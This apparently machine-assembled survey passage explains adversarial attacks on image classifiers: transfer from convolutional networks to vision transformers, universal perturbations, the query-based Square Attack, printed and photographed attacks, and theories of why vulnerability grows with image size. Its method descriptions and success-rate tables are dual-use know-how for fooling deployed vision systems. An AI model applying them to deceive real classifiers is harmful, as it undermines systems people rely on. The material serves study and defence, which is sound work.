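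### From convolutional networks to transformers

All of those networks were convolutional. Vision transformers are built differently, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same adversarial examples to fool them. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, and tested them on seven other standard networks. The table shows five of the many attacks they compared and four of the networks, including two transformers, ViT and Swin.

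| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Iterating FGSM doubles its success on ResNet-50 and lowers it on every other network. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share. The better attacks all reduce this overfitting. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction of the steps. MEF searches for a region where the loss stays high for neighbouring images too, so the attack is less likely to fail on a network with a slightly different decision boundary.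 OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

These success rates count every wrong answer, so they may include images that a network would have misclassified anyway. This matters most for the adversarially trained network in the benchmark. Nearly all the gradient-based attacks, including the weakest, scored between 40% and 50% against it, which suggests that many of those errors would have occurred without the attack. OPS reached 60.9% against the same network.

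Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transferred less well than older ones, apparently because their designers had compared them with weak alternatives.

Other recent results vary just as widely. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports an average success rate of 20.3% on nine transformers for a basic iterated attack made on several networks at once. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 93.58% on a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers, using a new attack made on a single transformer, DeiT-B, with a budget of 16/255. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks made on the transformer ViT-B/16 fool Inception v3 much more often than attacks made on Inception v3 fool ViT-B/16.

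A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a network is robust. ViT looked nearly immune to the iterated attack but had almost no resistance to OPS, although both attacks used the same source network and budget.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would change a network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

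1. Add v to the next image. If the network's answer has already changed, move on to the following image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes the altered image across the decision boundary.
3. Add that change to v, and project v back into the budget.

The algorithm repeats the pass until v changes the classifier's answer on a chosen share of the training images. It may need several passes, partly because projection can undo some of the earlier progress.

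Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10/255. They then added each perturbation to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the fooling rate under the prediction-change definition, which is the share of images on which the network's prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Each row shows one perturbation, and each column shows the network tested. CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet.

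| Made for | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
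| VGG-F | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The diagonal cells show how well a perturbation works across images on the network it was made for, and the other cells show how well it works across images on a different network. A perturbation made for VGG-19 changes the answer on more than half of the images for every network in the table, although the attacker has seen neither the images nor the other networks. Transfer is strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

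Under an L2 budget of 2,000 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), the perturbations fooled the networks they were computed for on 82.0% to 90.3% of the validation images. Random noise of the same length fooled CaffeNet on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report distances that put this budget at about 40 times the length of the smallest perturbation that fools a network on a typical image, but about a tenth of the length that random noise would need.

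With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of the validation set. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used a different method and reports a fooling rate of 56% from as few as 16 images.

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each of many images and kept only its direction. A small number of common directions accounted for much of the variation among them. A random perturbation built from the 100 most important directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise of the same length. The decision boundaries near different images evidently have related orientations, and the algorithm finds a combination of directions that crosses many of these boundaries at once.

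Many such perturbations exist. Running the algorithm with the images in a different order produced clearly different ones that met the same conditions. This may be why training on them helped only a little. After VGG-F was trained for five more rounds with ten universal perturbations made for it, a new perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

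*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) uses one perturbation per class instead of one for all images, and reports fooling rates of 87.49% on MNIST, 51.75% on CIFAR-10 and 34% to 51% on ImageNet. The perturbation budgets were 0.3, 16/255 and 10/255 respectively, so the rates do not show which dataset is most vulnerable.

### Attacks that query the model

An attacker who can submit images to a model and see its class scores does not need another network. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs only this access. The L-infinity version described in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε.

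At each later step, the attack picks a square at a random position and chooses a sign for each colour channel. It uses that sign to set every value in the square to the original plus or minus ε, keeping the result within the valid range. It then queries the model and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 crop, and shrink on a fixed schedule to about 3 by 3, so later steps make finer changes.

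Squares work well against convolutional networks because a compact block of changed pixels fills the filter's window at more positions than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

They tested three undefended ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

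| Network | Budget | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Inception v3 | L2 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 5 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | L2 5 | 99.2% | 377 | 109 |

The median of one query for VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone, which were not fitted to the network or the images, fooled it on at least half of the images. The budget of 0.05, about 13/255, is larger than the usual ImageNet budget, but the result shows how strongly a convolutional network can react to a simple repeated pattern.

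Gradient masking weakens PGD under an L2 budget on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. With a budget of 2.5, 100 restarts of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

Querying is far more dependable than transfer because the attacker sees whether each change has helped. However, it requires access to the model, often for hundreds of queries per image, which an operator could notice or limit. Some services return only the predicted label, so Square Attack can't be used on them in this form. Other query attacks need only the label, but each query gives the attacker less information.

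### Printed and photographed images

An attack is also harder when the image must pass through a camera before it reaches the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples for Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light. Software then cropped each picture from the photograph and passed it to the network. The researchers did not adjust the attacks for the printer or the camera.

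The next table shows the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images in each setting. The last column gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly after they are photographed.

| Attack | Budget | Altered files | Photos of altered images | Photos of unaltered images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
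| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 4/255 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

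Repeated steps towards the least likely class were the most effective attack on the image files but the least effective on photographs of them. At 4/255, this attack left the network only one percentage point less accurate on photographs of altered images than on photographs of unaltered ones, a difference of about one image. FGSM at 16/255 lost almost none of its effect in the photographs. Iterative attacks were similarly fragile in the transfer tests, where their perturbations depended on fine details and failed when those details changed.

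High confidence did not make an attack more durable. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, with a score of at least 0.8 for its answer. Photographing these images destroyed 87.5% of the least-likely-class examples at 16/255, more than in the random sample. In separate tests on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of those made by the iterated attacks, which suggests why photographing does so much damage.

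Some printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different network, so they worked both through a camera and on another model. The demonstration used a few pictures and gave no success rate.

### How closely the sensitive directions agree

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. They argued that different networks learn similar weights for the same task, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with another's. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by measuring the angles between the input gradients of their five networks. They found cosines close to zero, meaning the gradients were almost at right angles, and concluded that the explanation does not hold for large networks.

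Transfer is still possible at such angles. If a flat boundary lies at distance D from an image, a perturbation in another direction must have length D divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest route. For random noise on an ImageNet crop, the cosine is about 0.0026, which gives the factor of 388 mentioned earlier. A cosine of 0.05 would also look close to zero, but the perturbation would need to be only 20 times as long as D. The 0.05 is illustrative, not measured, but it fits the results of Liu and colleagues, in which changes of just over one brightness level rarely transferred and changes of 23 levels usually did.

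The networks also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. When two networks both misclassified an image made for VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label, out of 999 possible, in 13% to 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of all five networks on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish and found that the boundaries nearly coincided. VGG-16 also misclassified a small region close to the photograph that the other networks did not, so a perturbation that ends there fools only VGG-16.

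The evidence therefore suggests that networks share some sensitive directions, perhaps because they rely on the same image features, and that each also has some of its own. An attack on one network will usually use both kinds unless something forces it towards the shared ones. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot predict how much of a given perturbation's effect will transfer to it.

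## Whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues first proposed the nearly linear behaviour of networks as the reason adversarial examples exist, and later used it to explain transfer. In their account, an image with more pixels lets an attacker make more small changes, whose effects add up. If they are right, an ImageNet classifier, with 192 times as many input values as an MNIST one, should be fooled by a much smaller change per pixel, all else being equal.

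### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues start their argument from the fact that an ordinary image file stores each pixel value in steps of 1/255. Two images that differ by less than this in every pixel value are practically the same, so a classifier should give them the same label if the classes are well separated.

A single unit computes a score w·x from n pixel values, so a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the most effective perturbation is the FGSM one, which moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the average weight magnitude is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", meaning that the unit responds to whatever matches its weights, even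 if other signals in the image are much stronger.

The remaining premise is that deep networks behave enough like this one unit. ReLU and maxout units compute functions made of straight pieces, because these are easy to train. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, but designers tune sigmoid networks so that the units stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits, which rose and fell in long straight segments.

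How fast the effect grows depends on the weights. Suppose each of the d weights has magnitude 1/√d, which is typical of a unit before training. A fully aligned change of ε then moves the score by ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the d contributions of ε/√d mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √d × ε/√d = ε. For a change of 4/255 per pixel value:

| Input dimension d | Shift from an aligned change | Typical shift from random signs |
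|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.44 | 0.016 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 6.09 | 0.016 |

For an image with typical pixel values around 0.5, an untrained unit of this kind gives a score of about 0.5, positive or negative, whatever the image size. A perturbation aligned with the unit's weights changes the score by slightly less than that amount on MNIST and by twelve times that amount on ImageNet. Random noise barely changes the score on either dataset.

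This is also why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with two kinds of random noise, each up to 0.25 per pixel. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM digits, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training a larger network on FGSM digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. When they built deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attack, the models fitted even their training images badly. They believed that the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

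### The image's own score can grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the argument considers only one term of the sum w·x + w·η. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, w·η grows in proportion to n, but so can w·x, the score of the unaltered image. Their ratio then stays the same, and so does the change per pixel needed to reverse the label.

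Tanay and Griffin tested whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool, using linear classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They used digits of 28 by 28 pixels and the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little random noise added to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √n, where n is the number of pixels, gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the required change per pixel was nearly the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

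This is because the trained weights look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so enlarging the digits enlarges that same smooth picture. Neighbouring pixels of a stroke have similar values and similar weights, so their contributions add up, as those of the attacker's changes do. An untrained unit's weights have no such relation to the image, so only the attacker's contributions add up.

A linear classifier can take many pixels as input and still be hard to fool with small changes. Tanay and Griffin construct artificial 100 by 100 pixel images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

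Enlarging an image by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies cannot force a classifier to be more fragile. Any classifier for the small image can also classify the large one if each block is averaged first. Changing each pixel by at most ε moves each average by at most ε, so the large-image classifier is exactly as robust per pixel as the original. Training a classifier on the enlarged images may still produce a fragile one.

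### The square-root law

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) make the most developed case that image size really affects how easily a classifier is fooled. They look for the cause in the classifiers rather than the images, and start with how much an attack increases the loss.

If g is the input gradient, the largest rise in the loss within a small budget ε is

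damage ≈ ε × ‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm, the measure of the gradient's size that goes with the attacker's measure of the perturbation. Under an L-infinity budget the best perturbation follows the signs of g, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an L2 budget the best perturbation is parallel to g, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of g. In the earlier FGSM example, with the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the damage was 0.08. Under an L2 budget of the same size it would be 0.1 × 0.548 = 0.055.

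Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the typical change per pixel constant so that images of different sizes can be compared fairly. For an image with d pixel values, an L-infinity budget of ε then corresponds to an L2 budget of ε√d. If a typical gradient entry has magnitude a, the damage is ε × (d × a) under the L-infinity budget and (ε√d) × (√d × a) under the L2 budget, both of which equal εda. The gradient entries would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the damage from growing with image size.

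Networks start training with random weights, and designers set the variance of each unit's weights in inverse proportion to its number of inputs so that the signal doesn't grow or fade from layer to layer. The initial weights of a unit connected to d pixels therefore shrink only as 1/√d. Changing each pixel by ε can then shift the unit's output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had described growth in proportion to d, which holds only if the weights stay the same size as their number rises.

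Adding layers doesn't change the typical size of the gradient with respect to a pixel. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along the way is off. A fully connected network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths from a pixel to an output. The squared contribution of each path averages 1/(784 × 100 × 50), because the factor of 2 in the variance of the weights makes up for the half of the ReLUs that are off. The contributions are uncorrelated, so the average squared gradient is the sum of these averages, 5,000/(784 × 5,000) = 1/784. The sizes of the hidden layers cancel, as would those of any further layers, so a typical gradient entry is 1/√784 = 1/28.

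The theorem assumes that

- each ReLU switches off half the time, independently of the weights;
- the units form layers, and no path visits a layer twice;
- every weight has mean 0 and variance 2 divided by its unit's number of inputs;
- the weights in different layers are independent;
- any two weights of the same unit are uncorrelated;
- the paths from every pixel to the output pass through units with the same numbers of inputs.

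The condition on paths holds exactly for fully connected networks and nearly for convolutional ones, where pixels at the edge of the image have fewer paths. The conditions on the weights hold by design when training begins but fail once training changes the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and rely on experiments for trained networks.

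The theorem does not cover residual networks. Each block in a ResNet adds its input unchanged to its output, and this shortcut acts as a weight fixed at 1, which breaks the condition that weights have mean 0. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to extend to these networks but do not prove it. This is a considerable gap because many of the ImageNet experiments use ResNets.

Average pooling can also remove the dependence on image size, at least before training. A layer that averages a block of *a* values gives each a weight of 1/a, whereas random initial weights would be about 1/√a. If a network reduces the image to a single value per channel using only such averages between its convolutions, its gradient entries shrink as 1/d, which cancels the effect of adding pixels. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks with average pooling, 20 with max pooling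 and 20 with strided layers, which shrink the image by skipping positions. Accuracy was about the same for all three, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. But their gradients grew to about ten times their initial size during training, so the advantage was smaller than expected from the theorem.

### CIFAR-10 enlarged, ImageNet reduced

To test whether the law holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of weights. They spaced out the positions that each filter reads so that the filters covered the same part of the picture at every size.

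After training, the sum of absolute gradient entries, averaged over test images, grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, as it does before training. It therefore rose about eightfold as images went from 32 to 256 pixels a side. The share of images whose predicted label an attack could change also rose, while accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level and a fortieth of the usual 8/255. The approximation behind the law is most accurate for small changes, so the law should work best at budgets like this. In separate CIFAR-10 experiments with a budget of 0.5%, gradient size still predicted vulnerability very closely across networks trained with several different methods.

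Adversarial training makes vulnerability depend less on image size. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used in training, vulnerability grew more slowly with size and eventually stopped growing. Accuracy barely fell until about the point where the dependence on size had nearly vanished. Networks with the same accuracy were then about equally vulnerable at every size, as if the images had been shrunk back to 32 by 32 before classification.

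Even without a defence, the gradients on the training images fell during training and became independent of image size, but those on the test images rose and still scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its initial gradient properties away from the images it has trained on.

Copied pixels contain no new information, so they repeated the test with real detail. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12, with about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, and downsampled these to make smaller versions. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before. But this time, with adversarial training, the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the smaller ones. Shrinking photographs to protect a classifier therefore removes detail that adversarial training could use.

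### Batch normalisation and other explanations

The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests used batch normalisation, which takes each unit's values over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that this is why the law still held after training. When they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, which penalises large weights, vulnerability no longer depended on input dimension. They conclude that the two are not inherently related.

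A plausible mechanism is that batch normalisation cancels any overall scaling of a unit's weights. If all the weights halve, the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by halves too, so the unit's output stays the same. Weight decay can therefore make a network less sensitive much more easily without batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation also lowers robustness at a fixed image size. Galloway and colleagues tested an eight-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, using a PGD attack with a budget well below 8/255. The network kept 52.9% accuracy without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it, although clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. The theorem describes untrained networks, so this result does not contradict it, but it does show that the growth in vulnerability with image size after training depends on how the network is trained.

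The content of the images also affects how easily a classifier is fooled. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) finds CIFAR-10 far more susceptible to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to a similar input dimension. It also reports that, without adversarial training, a classifier for enlarged digits is far more susceptible than one for the originals. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varies the input size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Robustness generally fell as images grew, but it was also worse for the smallest images under every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Those images may have lost too much detail to classify reliably.

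The right measure of a change also depends on where the extra pixels come from. Enlarging a digit by copying pixels increases its L2 norm, so it is fair to compare the change per pixel. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) instead adds a grey border around MNIST digits, which leaves the digits and the distances between them unchanged. L2 is the fairer measure in this case, because the added border pixels lower the per-pixel average even when the total change stays the same. The paper's theory predicts that the L2 change needed to fool a classifier will shrink as the border widens, then level off.

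### The same photographs at four resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported the largest test of image size so far. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the same pictures appear at every resolution. The largest version has 39 times as many pixels as the smallest.

The experiments used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

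For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. Each came in four versions (undefended, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training), for a total of 192 networks.

The attack was a form of PGD that had no effective limit on the total change and stopped as soon as the network's label was wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change per pixel value. They reported the MSE at which the attack succeeds on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The next table gives this MSE, in units of 10⁻⁵, for the most robust network at each resolution.

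| Dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.68 | 5.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.308 | 23-fold |

On Food-30, the typical change per pixel value (the square root of the MSE) falls from 4.5 brightness levels to 1.9. On ResynthDB, it falls from 2.2 levels to less than half a level. Rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file could undo much of a change that small. The change also falls at every other attack success rate, not only at 90%.

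Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become consistently easier to make as the input dimension rises. This is true of the change per pixel. The total change is another matter, because there are 39 times as many pixels to change. The squared L2 size equals the MSE times the number of pixel values, which is 12,288 at the lowest resolution and 480,000 at the highest. For Food-30, the L2 size is therefore √(12,288 × 0.000316) = 1.97 at 64 pixels a side and √(480,000 × 0.0000568) = 5.22 at 400. The same conversion for the whole table gives:

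| Dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Rise from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 1.6-fold |
| Food-30 | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 2.65-fold |
| ResynthDB | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.3-fold |

By this measure, the most robust network takes more effort to fool at 400 pixels a side than at 64 on all three datasets.

These numbers can be compared with the predictions of the two theories from 2016 and 2019. If only the change per pixel matters, as with Tanay and Griffin's digits, the MSE should stay constant and the L2 size should rise 6.25-fold, in proportion to the side of the image. Under the √d law, the effect of a given change per pixel grows as √d. If the correct class's lead over the others stays fixed, the change needed per pixel falls as 1/√d and the MSE falls as 1/d, which here means a 39-fold fall in MSE and no change in L2 size. The results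 for the most robust networks lie between these two predictions, with Food-30 about halfway on a logarithmic scale and ResynthDB closest to the √d law.

A fall of less than 39-fold does not refute the law. The networks usually had higher clean accuracy on the larger images, which suggests that the correct class also had a larger lead for an attacker to overcome.

The L2 change needed to fool a classifier also isn't roughly constant across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the Carlini-Wagner results, attacks with a random target class needed the smallest L2 change on CIFAR-10, although its input dimension is between those of MNIST and ImageNet.

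### What else changes with resolution

On VegSeed, the most robust network is an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels a side and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The 15-fold fall in MSE comes largely from this change of network. For the ResNet-50 alone, MSE falls 5.6-fold, the same as for the ResNet-50 that is most robust on Food-30 at every size.

On ResynthDB, the best network at 64 pixels a side is not the best at 400, so the table shows a smaller fall in MSE than some individual networks have. The best at 64 pixels is an adversarially trained MobileNet. Its MSE falls 342-fold by 400 pixels, and its L2 distance drops from 0.93 to 0.32. An undefended ResNet-50's MSE falls 132-fold, and its L2 distance drops from 0.29 to 0.16. Both networks are easier to fool on larger images by either measure, and by more than the √d law implies. The fall in the table is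 only 23-fold because the best classifier at 400 pixels, CLIP with JPEG compression, is much harder to fool at that size.

ResynthDB is an unusual task because generators may leave traces in the finest detail of an image, detail that shrinking the image removes. A network trained on small versions would then have to rely on coarser differences, which are harder to alter with tiny changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where a classifier depends on weak cues. If so, part of the fall comes from what the larger images contain rather than from the number of pixels itself.

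Pretraining also complicates the comparison between resolutions. Three of the four kinds of network were pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth used CLIP. Features learned from ImageNet photographs may suit images of 256 pixels a side better than images of 64, which would give networks a better starting point at the higher resolution.

Adversarial training may not have been equally strong at every resolution either. The attack used in training took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step has an L2 length of 0.01, as is common in this kind of attack, the training perturbations could not exceed an L2 size of 2. This limit allows 39 times less MSE at 400 pixels a side than at 64, so the adversarially trained networks would have been trained on much fainter changes at high resolution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the undefended networks on Food-30 show falls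 of between 6.5-fold and 28-fold.

CLIP always takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so the classifier built on it enlarges small images and shrinks large ones. The network has 150,528 inputs at every image resolution, so the number of inputs cannot explain why the MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 falls 6.5-fold as resolution rises. Larger images contain more detail and also give the attacker finer control. When CLIP's preprocessing enlarges an image from 64 pixels a side, it blends neighbouring pixels, so the attacker cannot set the 224 by 224 values independently.

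### Reaching a chosen class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether targeted attacks need less distortion, relative to untargeted ones, as images grow. At each resolution, they took the most robust network, targeted every class in turn, and recorded the MSE needed for 90% success, both averaged over the target classes and for the hardest one. The table shows how many times larger these MSEs are than the MSE for an untargeted attack.

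| Dataset and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Forcing a classifier to choose a specific wrong class never required more than about 6.5 times the MSE, or 2.5 times the L2 distance, needed to force any wrong class. The targeted attack was practically feasible for every pair of original and target class. On VegSeed and Food-30, this ratio is lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest. On ResynthDB, it falls and then rises to slightly above its starting value as resolution increases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuation in very small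 perturbations, but the most robust network also changes across those resolutions, from MobileNet to EfficientNet to the CLIP classifier.

As resolution rises, the absolute gap in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks narrows on all three datasets. On Food-30, it falls from 80.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.24 × 10⁻⁵. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the MSE of both attacks also falls, so the gap would shrink even if their ratio stayed the same. In L2, the gap widens on Food-30 (from 1.7 to 3.2) and ResynthDB, and narrows only on VegSeed.

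Their theorem predicts that the extra perturbation needed to target a specific class becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows. It assumes that the classifier assigns every class at least a fixed share V of the space of possible images, however many pixels there are. Targeting one class then adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 distance within which the theorem guarantees success. With 30 classes of equal share, this is 1.04 at any resolution. A constant extra distance adds less to the MSE when it is spread over more pixels.

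The measured gaps on Food-30 are larger than 1.04 and grow with resolution. A class could occupy much less than a thirtieth of the space, and the theorem would then allow a larger gap, but not one that grows with resolution. The theorem also requires the images of each class to be spread out over that space, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' own measurements show them packed into a tiny part of it.

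## Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimension

The theorem on targeted attacks extends results that several teams proved in 2018. They showed that, under certain assumptions about the data, every classifier of high-dimensional inputs has adversarial examples, whatever its design or training. If those assumptions hold for photographs, no defence can fully succeed. The proofs all use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

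### Most points lie near any large set

On the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each point's squared coordinates add up to 1. They therefore average 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072, the input dimension of CIFAR-10. A point's height above or below the equator is one of its coordinates, so in 3,072 dimensions nearly every point lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever axis defines it.

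Now the lower half of the sphere is red. The table shows how much of the whole sphere is more than 0.1 away from the red half, measured along the surface. The first figure is exact, and the others are upper limits from a formula in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi and colleagues.

| Dimension n | Share of the sphere more than 0.1 from the red half |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
| 784 (MNIST) | at most 1.25% |
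| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | at most 1 in 7 million |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | at most 1 in 10³²⁷ |

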